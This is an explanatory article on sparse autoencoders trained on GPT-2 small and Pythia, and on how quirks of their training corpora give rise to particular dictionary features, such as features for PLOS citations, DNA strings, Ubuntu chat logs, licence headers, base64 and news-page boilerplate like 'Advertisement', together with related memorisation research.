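# Training-corpus-specific features in sparse autoencoder dictionaries

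## Sparse autoencoders and the text behind GPT-2 and Pythia

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It reconstructs that activity using only a few active units out of many thousands. People can often name what activates a unit, such as Arabic script or the word "the" in mathematical prose. A unit, together with the direction it adds to the reconstruction and the inputs that activate it, is a feature (many papers say "latent"). All the features of one SAE make up its dictionary. Researchers use dictionaries to study what a model represents and to change its output by turning features up or down.

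A corpus-specific feature exists, or has its own place in the dictionary, because of what a particular body of text contains or repeats. For example, GPT-2 and the Pythia models, two families of small public language models, have features for the word "Advertisement" left over between the paragraphs of news stories. A general feature recurs in capable language models even when their training corpora differ. The difference matters when applying findings from one model to another. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early and detailed SAE study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) thought that many of their features were universal and that others were "very likely idiosyncratic to the dataset".

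### Activations and the SAE

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it computes lists of numbers called activations, and it uses the last list to compute a score, called a logit, for each token that might come next. GPT-2 and Pythia are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through every layer. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately, expanding it into a wider set of units called neurons, damping some of them, and adding the result back. The residual stream is 768 numbers wide in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and 512 wide in Pythia-70M, which has 6.

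Single neurons are hard to interpret. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. These directions overlap, but the overlap causes little interference because few features are active at once. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

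Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation vector at one token, with $d$ numbers in it, and let the SAE have $m$ features, with $m$ usually much larger than $d$. The encoder turns $\mathbf{x}$ into feature activations:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of $\mathbf{f}$ can be exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

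$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes, and $f_i$ is how strongly it writes it. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the biases $\mathbf{b}$ to make the following loss small on average over a large sample of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by $\lambda$, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. The columns of $W_d$ must have length one, since otherwise training could lower the second term by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

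The penalty has a side effect: it pulls every activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, working at OpenAI, avoided this with a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and zeroes the rest:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

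Since $k$ already limits the number of active features, the loss needs no sparsity penalty. A third variant, JumpReLU, zeroes any activation below a threshold learned separately for each feature.

These losses reward reconstruction and sparsity, and none has a term for meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that whether an SAE has recovered a particular structure is a separate question. The loss is also an average over text, so common patterns in the sample influence the dictionary more than rare ones. A feature's density is the share of tokens on which it is active. Bricken and colleagues gave a typical range of one token in a thousand to one in a million, and they expected the rare features to be harder for an SAE to find. A one-in-a-million feature would be active about 8,000 times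 in the 8 billion activation vectors they trained on, but only about 300 times in a run of 300 million tokens.

### Dashboards and automatic explanations

Trained features come without labels, so to find out what a feature responds to, researchers run the model over some text, record where the feature is active and collect the results on a page called a feature dashboard. A typical dashboard shows passages with the active tokens shaded, a histogram of activation strengths, the feature's density, and lists of the output tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers most. Bricken and colleagues' interface drew on 100 million tokens, ten from each stretch of text, with four tokens of context on either side. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts dashboards for many open dictionaries.

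Dashboards show the passages with the highest activation first, and these can mislead, as Joseph Bloom (2024) noted in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* when releasing a set of dashboards. A feature may seem to have a single meaning at its highest activations but respond to a mix of unrelated text at lower ones. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled passages from evenly spaced bands of activation when they judged how interpretable their features were.

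A dictionary with tens of thousands of features is too large to label by hand, so researchers often use a second language model to label it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) took 64-token fragments from the first 50,000 lines of a web corpus and measured each feature's activation on every token. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activation, with activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and asked it to explain the feature. GPT-3.5 then used that explanation to predict the activations on five more high-activation fragments and five random ones. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. GPT-4's explanation of one feature, as instances of the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55, while its explanation of another,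 as "legal terms and court case references", scored 0.19.

Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label as weak evidence if it rests only on selected activating examples. The evidence is stronger if the label predicts activity on unseen passages, and stronger still if it holds when tested on hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the trigger but lack it. On Neuronpedia, gpt-4o-mini labels one Pythia feature "occurrences of file license information". That label is therefore a hypothesis based on a handful of passages, taken from text that somebody chose.

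### WebText, OpenWebText and the Pile

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, excluding Wikipedia. It published the model in 2019 but never released the corpus, apart from a sample of 250,000 documents from the test split. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen then rebuilt the corpus as OpenWebText by collecting links from Reddit again, downloading the pages and discarding near-duplicates. Their version is about the same size, but its contents differ because some pages had changed or vanished and the two teams used slightly different software to extract text from web pages. The choice of software matters because it affects how much debris, such as advertising markers and photo captions, remains in the text.

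Pythia's corpus is the Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection that the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 subsets. Pile-CC holds general web pages, PubMed Central and PubMed Abstracts hold biomedical papers, FreeLaw holds American court opinions, GitHub holds source code, and ArXiv holds preprints, mostly as LaTeX source. Other subsets hold patents, books, film subtitles, Stack Exchange questions and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. OpenWebText2 is a larger collection built using WebText's method, so the corpora behind GPT-2 and Pythia are not independent.

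EleutherAI also made a deduplicated Pile by discarding near-copies of documents, which cut it from roughly 300 billion tokens to 207 billion. The procedure compares whole documents, so two long code files that share a licence header but contain different code are both kept, along with their headers. Deduplication therefore reduces repeated text but leaves passages shared by otherwise different documents, which are the kind of repetition that matters most here.

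GPT-2 small became a standard object of study because its weights are public, it runs on modest hardware, and many people had already studied it. Bloom gave the last reason for choosing it. It has stayed in use, and Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists releases from December 2023 to November 2026. For Pythia, EleutherAI trained models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each size once on the Pile and once on the deduplicated Pile. It also published the data, so anyone with a hypothesis about what triggers a Pythia feature can search the model's own training corpus for it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) credits the Pythia release with making the course of training visible through its many intermediate checkpoints and fixed data order. Pythia-160M is also one of two models behind the dictionaries in Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), a benchmark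 for comparing kinds of SAE. GPT-2 small and these small Pythia models are not capable by 2026 standards, so it remains unclear how far their features carry over to more capable models.

### Three bodies of text

Three sets of text affect what an SAE feature looks like and how it is interpreted. The pretraining corpus is the text used to train the language model. Researchers then run the dictionary training text through the trained model to get activations for the SAE. The dashboard text supplies the examples that people or an explaining model read to interpret the feature. The three can be the same but often differ.

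| Dictionary | Pretraining corpus | Dictionary training text | Dashboard text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model | the Pile | the Pile | the Pile |
| Cunningham and colleagues, Pythia-70M and 410M | the Pile | the Pile | OpenWebText |
| Bloom, GPT-2 small | WebText | OpenWebText | OpenWebText |
| Pythia-70M-deduped SAEs on Neuronpedia | deduplicated Pile | deduplicated Pile | the Pile without its copyrighted parts |

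Bloom trained 12 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, one per layer, using 300 million tokens of OpenWebText for each. Each SAE has 24,576 features, 32 times the residual stream's width of 768. They reconstruct the activations well. Replacing the real activations with the reconstructions raises the model's prediction loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer, with an average of 12 to 71 features active per token. But a quirk on their dashboards is primarily a quirk of OpenWebText. WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, probably had it too, since it was collected the same way, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this beyond the released sample.

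In Cunningham and colleagues' work, the mismatch occurs at the last step. They skipped any feature whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. A feature for something common in the Pile but rare on web pages shared on Reddit, such as a citation format in court opinions, could be skipped or explained from stray examples.

The dictionary for the first MLP layer of Pythia-70M-deduped has 32,768 features. Its dashboards on Neuronpedia draw on 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so a feature that fires on one token in a million would appear about four times. The prompts come from a copy of the Pile without Books3, BookCorpus2, OpenSubtitles, YoutubeSubtitles and OpenWebText2. If the SAE learned a feature for film subtitles, the dashboard lacks the best examples of it. The copy was also made from the original Pile, so the examples include duplicates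 that were removed from the training data for the model and the SAE.

Most open SAE suites in use in 2026 are for larger models, and the text behind them is harder to inspect. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models on text from the same distribution as the pretraining data, then fine-tuned them on chat data for the instruction-tuned versions. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, trained SAEs for seven Qwen models on in-house pretraining data. This keeps the dictionary training text close to the pretraining corpus, but outsiders can't read either one. Other suites use public text that the model's developers did not choose. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, released 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B trained on SlimPajama, a cleaned public imitation of the data behind the first Llama. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering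 Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

Evaluation may use yet another corpus. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the reconstruction error of released SAEs, including OpenAI's for GPT-2, on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. WebText deliberately excluded Wikipedia.

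For most of these suites, nobody outside the developer can count how often a feature's trigger occurred in pretraining. The SAEs that Neuronpedia lists for Olmo 3, a recent model family, are an exception because the developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data.

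## Reported features that follow quirks of the Pile and OpenWebText

Bricken and colleagues gave the fullest account of features that seem specific to one corpus. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on their one-layer model and gave each feature a code, such as A/1/3949 for feature 3949 in dictionary A/1, which has 4,096 features.

A dashboard's list of the output tokens that a feature promotes comes from a short calculation. Each token $t$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $\mathbf{u}_t$, and the model scores the token by taking the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream. If feature $i$ adds the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the residual stream, its logit weight on token $t$ is roughly

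$$w_{i,t} = \mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

In the one-layer model, only a normalisation step comes between the feature and the output, so these weights account for nearly all of the feature's effect. In the lower layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, the calculation leaves out everything that later layers do, and the lists of promoted tokens are noisier. These lists are still a useful check on an automatic label, because the labelling model is not given the weights.

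### Science papers and chat logs

Feature A/1/3949 is active on the token "pone" in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and occasionally on "pgen" and "pcbi". These are abbreviations for the journals PLOS ONE, PLOS Genetics and PLOS Computational Biology. The only token with a high logit weight is the full stop, which comes next in the citation. The feature is active on 0.02% of tokens. Its activation strengths form two clusters, and only the larger one has a single clear meaning, so Bricken and colleagues estimated that the journal abbreviations make up at least 0.01% of the Pile's tokens. They concluded that the Pile is strongly biased towards science. Arabic script, which is used for Arabic, Persian and Urdu, makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, at most 13 times the share of these abbreviations.

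The Pile holds so many PLOS papers because of its subject mix, but the trigger also depends on formatting. The published paper shows a number or an author's name where this text has "@pone.0082392". Some versions of Markdown, a plain-text format, mark a citation with an at sign followed by a key, so the string is probably left over from converting the papers. A corpus that took the same papers from PDF files might contain very few of these strings.

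The DNA feature, A/1/2937, is active on long runs of the capital letters A, T, C and G. To check this without relying on their own reading, Bricken and colleagues scored each string $s$ by how much better a DNA model explains it than ordinary token frequencies do:

$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \mathrm{DNA})}{P(s)}$$

Here $P(s \mid \mathrm{DNA})$ gives each of the four letters a probability of 1/4, and $P(s)$ is the product of the frequencies of the string's tokens. Each score covers at least two tokens because "CAT" is also an ordinary word. The feature's activations have a correlation of 0.8 with the sign of this score.

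Most of the displayed disagreements between the feature and the strict rule were DNA that the rule had missed, such as "TGG AGT", which contains a space. The feature is also active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", before any of the letters appear, and switching it off there makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow. This is good evidence about what the feature responds to, but it doesn't show how much the feature depends on training on the Pile. The suspected quirk is again the Pile's mix of subjects, which includes two large biomedical subsets.

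Another group of features covers logs of Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an old text chat system. These features form a loop in which each one raises the score of a certain token, and that token activates the next feature when it appears in the text. A typical line from this loop has a nickname in angle brackets followed by "lol ubuntu ;)". Bricken and colleagues correctly presumed that the Pile contains a lot of IRC chat about Linux. One of its 22 subsets, Ubuntu IRC, consists of logs from the chat channels of the Ubuntu version of Linux. The link to the corpus is easier to see here than for DNA because the Pile's creators chose to include this source as its own subset.

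The mix of subjects in the corpus may also explain some features for ordinary words. In the 16,384-feature dictionary, one feature raises the scores of "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" after the word "the", and another raises those of "dataset" and "classifier". ArXiv preprints would contain many words of both kinds, but Bricken and colleagues did not connect these features to any subset of the corpus. They presented them as examples of how larger dictionaries make finer distinctions.

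### Licence text

Some of the larger dictionaries, such as A/4, have a series of features that together complete the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". The series works like the chat-log loop but runs through the phrase once instead of repeating. Each feature is close to binary (either off or strongly on) and responds to a very specific situation. Bricken and colleagues regarded this as memorisation and were somewhat surprised to find anything so narrow in a model with 512 neurons.

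The phrase is standard legal wording that appears in the headers of popular open source licences. They inferred from this that it occurred many times in training, but did not report a count. The suspected quirk is the repetition of one passage at the top of many otherwise different files.

Pythia-70M also has many features with labels about licences and copyright, but there is less evidence for them. The table below lists ten of them, with each feature's density and some of its promoted tokens from Neuronpedia, and a shortened version of the label gpt-4o-mini wrote. Neuronpedia counts layers from zero.

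| Feature | Density | Automatic label | Promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 residual, 11719 | 0.138% | software licence permissions and conditions | icense, hereby, rights, harmless, whom, Permission, grant |
| Layer 2 residual, 29029 | 0.135% | software licensing and usage rights | rights, appellant, license, attorney, hereinafter |
| Layer 1 residual, 27574 | 0.063% | licences and licensing agreements | bsd, waiver, LICENSE, eligibility, copyrighted |
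| Layer 1 residual, 27939 | 0.049% | the GNU General Public License | assed, behalf, bsd, harmless, charset |
| Layer 2 MLP, 25173 | 0.050% | the Apache License | mostly single bytes; Materials |
| Layer 1 residual, 25110 | 0.154% | copyright and ownership rights | igned, ume, Reserved |
| Layer 2 residual, 11651 | 0.207% | years and copyright information | bos, boro, Olympics, WARRANTIES |
| Layer 0 MLP, 28744 | 1.020% | copyright statements or legal disclaimers | mostly single bytes |
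| Layer 0 MLP, 26851 | 1.687% | file licence information | finding, ye, hence, existence |
| Layer 2 residual, 10351 | 5.737% | copyright and other legal disclaimers | single bytes |

Feature 11719 has the best support. The widely used MIT licence begins "Permission is hereby granted" and later mentions "rights" and "persons to whom the Software is furnished", which accounts for most of the feature's list. "Harmless" comes from clauses in other licences that protect authors from legal claims. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that repeated licence text explains this feature. Feature 29029 has almost the same label and density, but its list also includes "appellant" and "attorney". These words are from court opinions, so the Pile's large legal subset is at least as likely an explanation as its source code.

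Labels that name a particular licence are more specific than the other evidence supports. Feature 27939 promotes nothing specific to the GNU General Public License, and "bsd" names a different family of licences. The list for feature 11651 includes "Olympics", which can follow a year whether or not the year is part of a copyright notice.

The labels in the last three rows cannot be right for most of their features' activity. Feature 10351 has a density of 5.737%, so it is active on about one token in 17, far more than legal disclaimers could account for. The label may still describe the feature's strongest activations, since density also counts weak ones. Even for the Arabic script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied closely, Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens where the feature's activation was above 5, but only 25% of those where it was barely active. Density therefore doesn't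 measure how often the named trigger occurs, even when the label is good.

Single bytes can also give a label false support. The tokenizer represents unusual characters as two or more bytes, and Neuronpedia displays each byte as a stand-in symbol. The promoted tokens for feature 28744 include "©" and "®", which appear to support a copyright label, but the "©" stands for a byte that ends both the copyright sign and the letter "é". Most of the other promoted tokens are also bytes, so the list fits accented or garbled text just as well as copyright notices.

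### Base64 and the tokenizer

Base64 represents binary data as text, using upper- and lowercase letters, digits, the plus sign and the slash. The resulting strings look random and appear in source code, emails and web addresses. In the 512-feature dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found one feature that seems to activate on every token of base64 strings. In A/1 they found three: A/1/2357 for letters, A/1/2364 for digits, and A/1/1544 for strings that decode to readable text.

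The digit feature depends on how the tokenizer splits text. The tokenizer's vocabulary comes from repeatedly merging pairs of pieces that often occur side by side, so two-digit numbers have their own tokens. It splits "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", never into "Bq", "8", "9" and "mp". After a single-digit token, the next token therefore can't be another digit, even in a random string. The letter and digit features promote almost the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives much lower weights to digits. thebasepoint (2023), one of the paper's authors, counted ten such exceptions on social media.

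This regularity comes from the tokenizer and would exist in any text that contained base64. It would disappear with a tokenizer that gives every digit its own token, as Gemma's does, because an "8" could then be followed by a "9". The corpus still matters because it has to contain enough base64 for the model to learn the pattern, and because the tokenizer's merges depend on the text used to build it.

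A/1/1544 was harder to explain, because it seemed to respond to some base64 strings but not others, with no obvious pattern. Its strong response to "ICAgICAg", base64 for six spaces, gave the team a clue. They then decoded the feature's top examples and found that all of them contained stretches that decoded to ASCII text, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. According to thebasepoint, the decoded text was usually a snippet of code.

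Base64 decodes only in groups of four characters, and an excerpt can begin in the middle of a group, so Bricken and colleagues decoded the stretch of each excerpt that gave the most readable characters. This could have produced readable text by luck, but they found none when they applied the same procedure to the top examples of the letter and digit features. The suspected quirk is that the Pile includes source code or similar files that somebody had converted to base64.

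Their automatic score for base64 worked much less well than the one for DNA. It counts a string as base64 if the string is more likely under random draws from the 64 characters than under ordinary token frequencies. Its correlation with the letter feature is only 0.38. They attributed this to the score being too broad, since it also picks up hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F and have their own feature.

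### "Advertisement" and other leftovers from web pages

In GPT-2 small, feature 133 in the layer 11 dictionary seems to respond to the word "Advertisement" left over between paragraphs of news stories. Neuronpedia gives its density as 0.043%, which would be about 1,350 of the 3.1 million tokens of dashboard text. The label from gpt-4o-mini is "instances of the word 'Advertisement.'" The three most strongly promoted tokens are "Advertisement", a line break and "advertisement", which is consistent with the word appearing on its own line. The word likely comes from the layout of news pages, though this is an inference, not a measurement like the density and promoted tokens.

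Layer 9 has at least three related features:

- Feature 45 has a density of 0.037% and promotes "advertisement", "Continue", "RELATED", "VIDEOS" and "Featured".
- Feature 10688 has a density of 0.048% and promotes "Advertisement", "RELATED" and "ONSORED", which is the end of "SPONSORED".
- Feature 7804 has a density of 0.008% and promotes "Thumbnails", "Continue" and several forms of "advertisement".

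These lists are clearer evidence of a page template than the three labels, which describe only advertising. For example, "Continue" fits the New York Times, whose pages used to follow the word "Advertisement" with "Continue reading the main story".

Other cases are doubtful. Feature 6827 in layer 10 (density 0.058%) has two conflicting labels on Neuronpedia. The label from gpt-3.5-turbo is "numerical values", while the one from gpt-4o-mini concerns advertisements or promotional material. The feature's top promoted token is "Advertisements", but it promotes "Translation", "Anonymous", "Official" and "Copyright" almost as strongly. All of these could begin a new line, so the feature may have more to do with headings than with adverts. A unit in a set of transcoders (relatives of the SAE) for layer 8 has a label about the word "Advertisement", but the tokens it promotes include "docking", "DOI"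 and "environment", according to Neuronpedia.

GPT-2 small also has features for many other parts of a web page. In each case below, the suspected quirk is a page template, and the description is shortened from an automatically generated label.

| Feature | Density | Automatic label | Promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, 22030 | 0.058% | image credits and sources | Flickr, Shutterstock, Getty |
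| Layer 8, 20616 | 0.022% | image credits | Shutterstock, Via, BuzzFeed |
| Layer 6, 779 | 0.140% | photographic credits | Newsletter, ONSORED, photos, Flickr |
| Layer 8, 6869 | 0.071% | newsletter subscriptions | newsletter, Updates, Subscribe, Podcast |
| Layer 9, 4428 | 0.018% | newsletter sign-ups | Continue, Submit, Emails, Preferences |
| Layer 7, 8330 | 0.047% | social media sharing | Pinterest, Tweet, Share, Print, Tumblr |
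| Layer 9, 2755 | 0.023% | the word "Share" on social media | holders, holder, Tweet, ership |
| Layer 10, 22989 | 0.040% | likes, loading indicators and social buttons | iframe, bookmark, Follow, Advertisement |
| Layer 4, 13579 | 0.008% | captions | Caption, Close, Thumbnails |
| Layer 11, 20152 | 0.038% | references to images | caption, copyright, gallery |
| Layer 2, 4157 | 0.005% | unsupported media playback | unsupported, WATCH |
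| Layer 6, 18233 | 0.009% | unsupported media playback | taboola, caption, playback |

Rare tokens such as "guiActive", "pmwiki" and "wcsstore" also rank high in several of these lists, and the table omits most of them. Bricken and colleagues excluded extremely rare tokens from their plots of logit weights. Without that step, fragments of computer code can appear in the list for a feature about photographs, and these fragments are little help in understanding what the feature does.

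Some of these features seem to follow a particular publisher's template. "Media playback is unsupported on your device" is a message from BBC pages, which also used to label pictures with "Image copyright" and "Image caption". The top two tokens for feature 20152 are "caption" and "copyright", which complete those labels. For another caption feature, in layer 6 with a density of 0.031%, gpt-3.5-turbo quoted the template "Image 1 of /9 Caption Close". But the tokens that feature promotes, such as "Photos", "IMAGES" and "Courtesy", suggest picture captions in general. Feature 13579 fits the template better because its top two tokens are "Caption" and "Close".

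The promoted tokens can also show that a feature is broader than its label. Feature 2755 has a label about sharing buttons, but it most strongly promotes "holders" and "holder", which complete "Shareholders" and "Shareholder". It probably responds to "Share" wherever it occurs, with buttons as the most common case in OpenWebText. Neuronpedia lists another layer 6 feature for unsupported playback, with a density of 0.027%. This feature promotes "behalf", "demand", "display" and "camera", which all commonly follow "on". It may be active on the "on" in "unsupported on your device", in which case its direction mostly carries information about an ordinary preposition.

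## How repeated text becomes a feature

A pattern in text becomes a feature only after two training runs. First, the language model must learn to represent the pattern, which depends on how often it occurs in the pretraining corpus. Then the SAE must learn a feature for it, which depends on how often it occurs in the text used to train the SAE. Both models have limited capacity, so they are more likely to learn a pattern that is repeated often.

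### Repetition in the language model

A language model's training loss is the average, over all tokens, of how badly the model predicted each one. If recognising a pattern lowers the loss by $g$ on a share $p$ of tokens, the average falls by $pg$. Both $p$ and $g$ are high for licence text, because it occurs in many files and its first few words determine almost every later token, so a model that knows the passage has a lower loss on each of them.

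Estimates of model capacity suggest that a small model can store very little of the Pile word for word. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-style models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Pythia-70M could store about 32 megabytes of the Pile's 825 gibibytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a lower estimate of about 0.8 bits per parameter, and *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work that found 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times.

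A toy experiment by Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), reported in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, suggested what form stored text might take. They trained a tiny network to compress lists of 10,000 numbers, nearly all zero, into two hidden dimensions and then rebuild them. With a small training set, the network gave each training example its own direction, and the examples sat at the corners of a regular polygon. Superposition suits memorised examples because only one is ever present at a time. With a large training set, the network gave directions to five of the 10,000 input variables, arranged as a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. As the training set grew between these sizes, the error on new examples rose and then fell.

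Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, extended the experiment by repeating one example in a training set of 30,000. Two or three copies changed nothing. With five copies, the network stored the example alongside four of the general variables and dropped the fifth. The stored example is the simplest known version of a corpus-specific feature. But the network had only two hidden dimensions, and Henighan and colleagues left open whether the result holds for real models. The best evidence that it does is the near-binary series of licence features, which Bricken and colleagues offered as an example of the same mechanism.

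Later work has measured how much repetition a model needs to memorise a sequence. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, with the $k$-th most common sequence appearing at a frequency proportional to $1/k$. Random bits have no grammar or meaning, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The models memorised the sequences roughly in order of frequency, up to a limit of 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter.

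The rarer sequences, which the models learned later, needed fewer repeats. In the 12-layer models, the number of repeats fell with a sequence's rank $k$ as $k^{-0.7}$, so a sequence of ten times the rank needed about a fifth as many. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped in new sequences partway through training, accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. The largest one-layer model learned some of the new sequences after seeing them once. The number of copies needed for a model to memorise a passage therefore depends on the model's size and on how much it has already learned.

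For ordinary text, memorisation depends more on the text's share of the corpus than on the number of copies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, repeating each item up to 256 times. Models trained on 100 billion tokens memorised the inserted text better than models that saw the same number of copies among 500 billion tokens. Models could also forget text that stopped appearing partway through training. Page templates and licence headers are spread across a shuffled corpus, so a model keeps training on them until the end.

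The copies don't have to be identical, which matters because licence headers differ in their years and names, and PLOS citations differ in their numbers. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100-token sequences into books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They then measured how well a test could tell these sequences from unseen ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Ten exact copies scored 0.90, a single copy scored 0.59, and one exact copy plus nine with 4 tokens changed scored 0.87. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), later research by de Montjoye's group found that copies with 10% of their text changed keep 60 to 80% of the effect.

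Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more and more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. A large model could therefore have features for content that its corpus repeats in different wordings, and searching the corpus for one string would miss most of that repetition.

These experiments measure what a model can recall or recognise, but they don't examine its features. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied how features emerge during pretraining. They used crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn one dictionary for several models or checkpoints at once. They compared Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, and measured how much each feature contributed to making verbs agree with their subjects.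 For a feature that detects the word ending "-ans", as in "vans", 53% of the total effect came at the earliest checkpoint and 15% at the last. For a feature that detects prepositions, 99% came at the last. A feature tied to one string may therefore be typical of an early stage of training and have little to do with the corpus. But Bayazit and colleagues examined only features that mattered for grammar, so their results don't show when features for boilerplate appear or whether they last.

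Some of what GPT-2 small learns early in training is stable. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five separately trained copies of the model to find neurons with a close match in another copy. The share of such neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of those matched at one checkpoint were still matched at the next. However, all five copies were trained on OpenWebText, so a neuron that responds to a quirk of that corpus could have a match as easily as a more general neuron.

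### The error that a feature removes

Once a model represents a pattern, the SAE's loss determines whether the pattern gets a feature. A simple case shows how. Suppose a pattern adds a direction of length one to the activations, at right angles to every other direction. It is present with strength $c$ on a share $p$ of tokens and absent from the rest. Without a feature for the pattern, the SAE has a squared error of $c^2$ on each of those tokens. With a feature active at strength $a$, the loss there is

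$$\ell(a) = (c-a)^2 + \lambda a$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of activation. Setting the derivative, $-2(c-a)+\lambda$, to zero gives the best activation:

$$a^* = c - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

This is the pull towards zero that led to the TopK design. At $a^*$ the remaining error is $\lambda^2/4$ and the penalty is $\lambda(c-\lambda/2)$, which add up to $\lambda c - \lambda^2/4$. Subtracting that from $c^2$ and multiplying by $p$ gives the average saving per token of text:

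$$\text{saving} = p\left(c - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \qquad \text{for } c > \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If $c$ is $\lambda/2$ or less, the best activation is zero and the feature saves nothing.

The table below illustrates this with invented values, $c = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$. With these values, each feature has an activation of 2.5 and reduces the loss by 6.25 on every token where its pattern occurs. The last column gives the number of occurrences in a training run of 300 million tokens, the amount Bloom used for each GPT-2 dictionary.

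| Pattern | Share of tokens | Average saving | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate, in a corpus full of it | 0.02% | 0.00125 | 60,000 |
| A rival concept | 0.001% | 0.0000625 | 3,000 |
| The same boilerplate, in a corpus with little of it | 0.0001% | 0.00000625 | 300 |

If the dictionary has room for one more feature, that feature will represent the boilerplate in the first corpus, where it saves 20 times as much as the rival concept. In the other corpus, the feature will represent the rival concept, which saves ten times as much as the boilerplate. The meaning of the two patterns doesn't affect either result. A share of 0.02% is also realistic, since it is the density of the PLOS journal feature.

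The strength $c$ is a property of the language model, so it reflects the pretraining corpus, while the share $p$ depends on the dictionary training text. A pattern can therefore lose its feature when researchers train the SAE on other text, even though the model represents it just as strongly. Strength also matters more than frequency because the formula squares $c - \lambda/2$, so doubling that term makes up for a pattern being four times rarer.

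Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) reached nearly the same result in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. In their simplest case, every pattern has strength 1, and a feature for a pattern saves $p(1-\lambda)$. The formula above gives $p(1-\lambda+\lambda^2/4)$ for $c = 1$, where the small extra term comes from letting the activation shrink. If all patterns are equally strong, a dictionary of $N$ features should cover the $N$ most common ones. Michaud et al. note that this fits Anthropic's earlier finding that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

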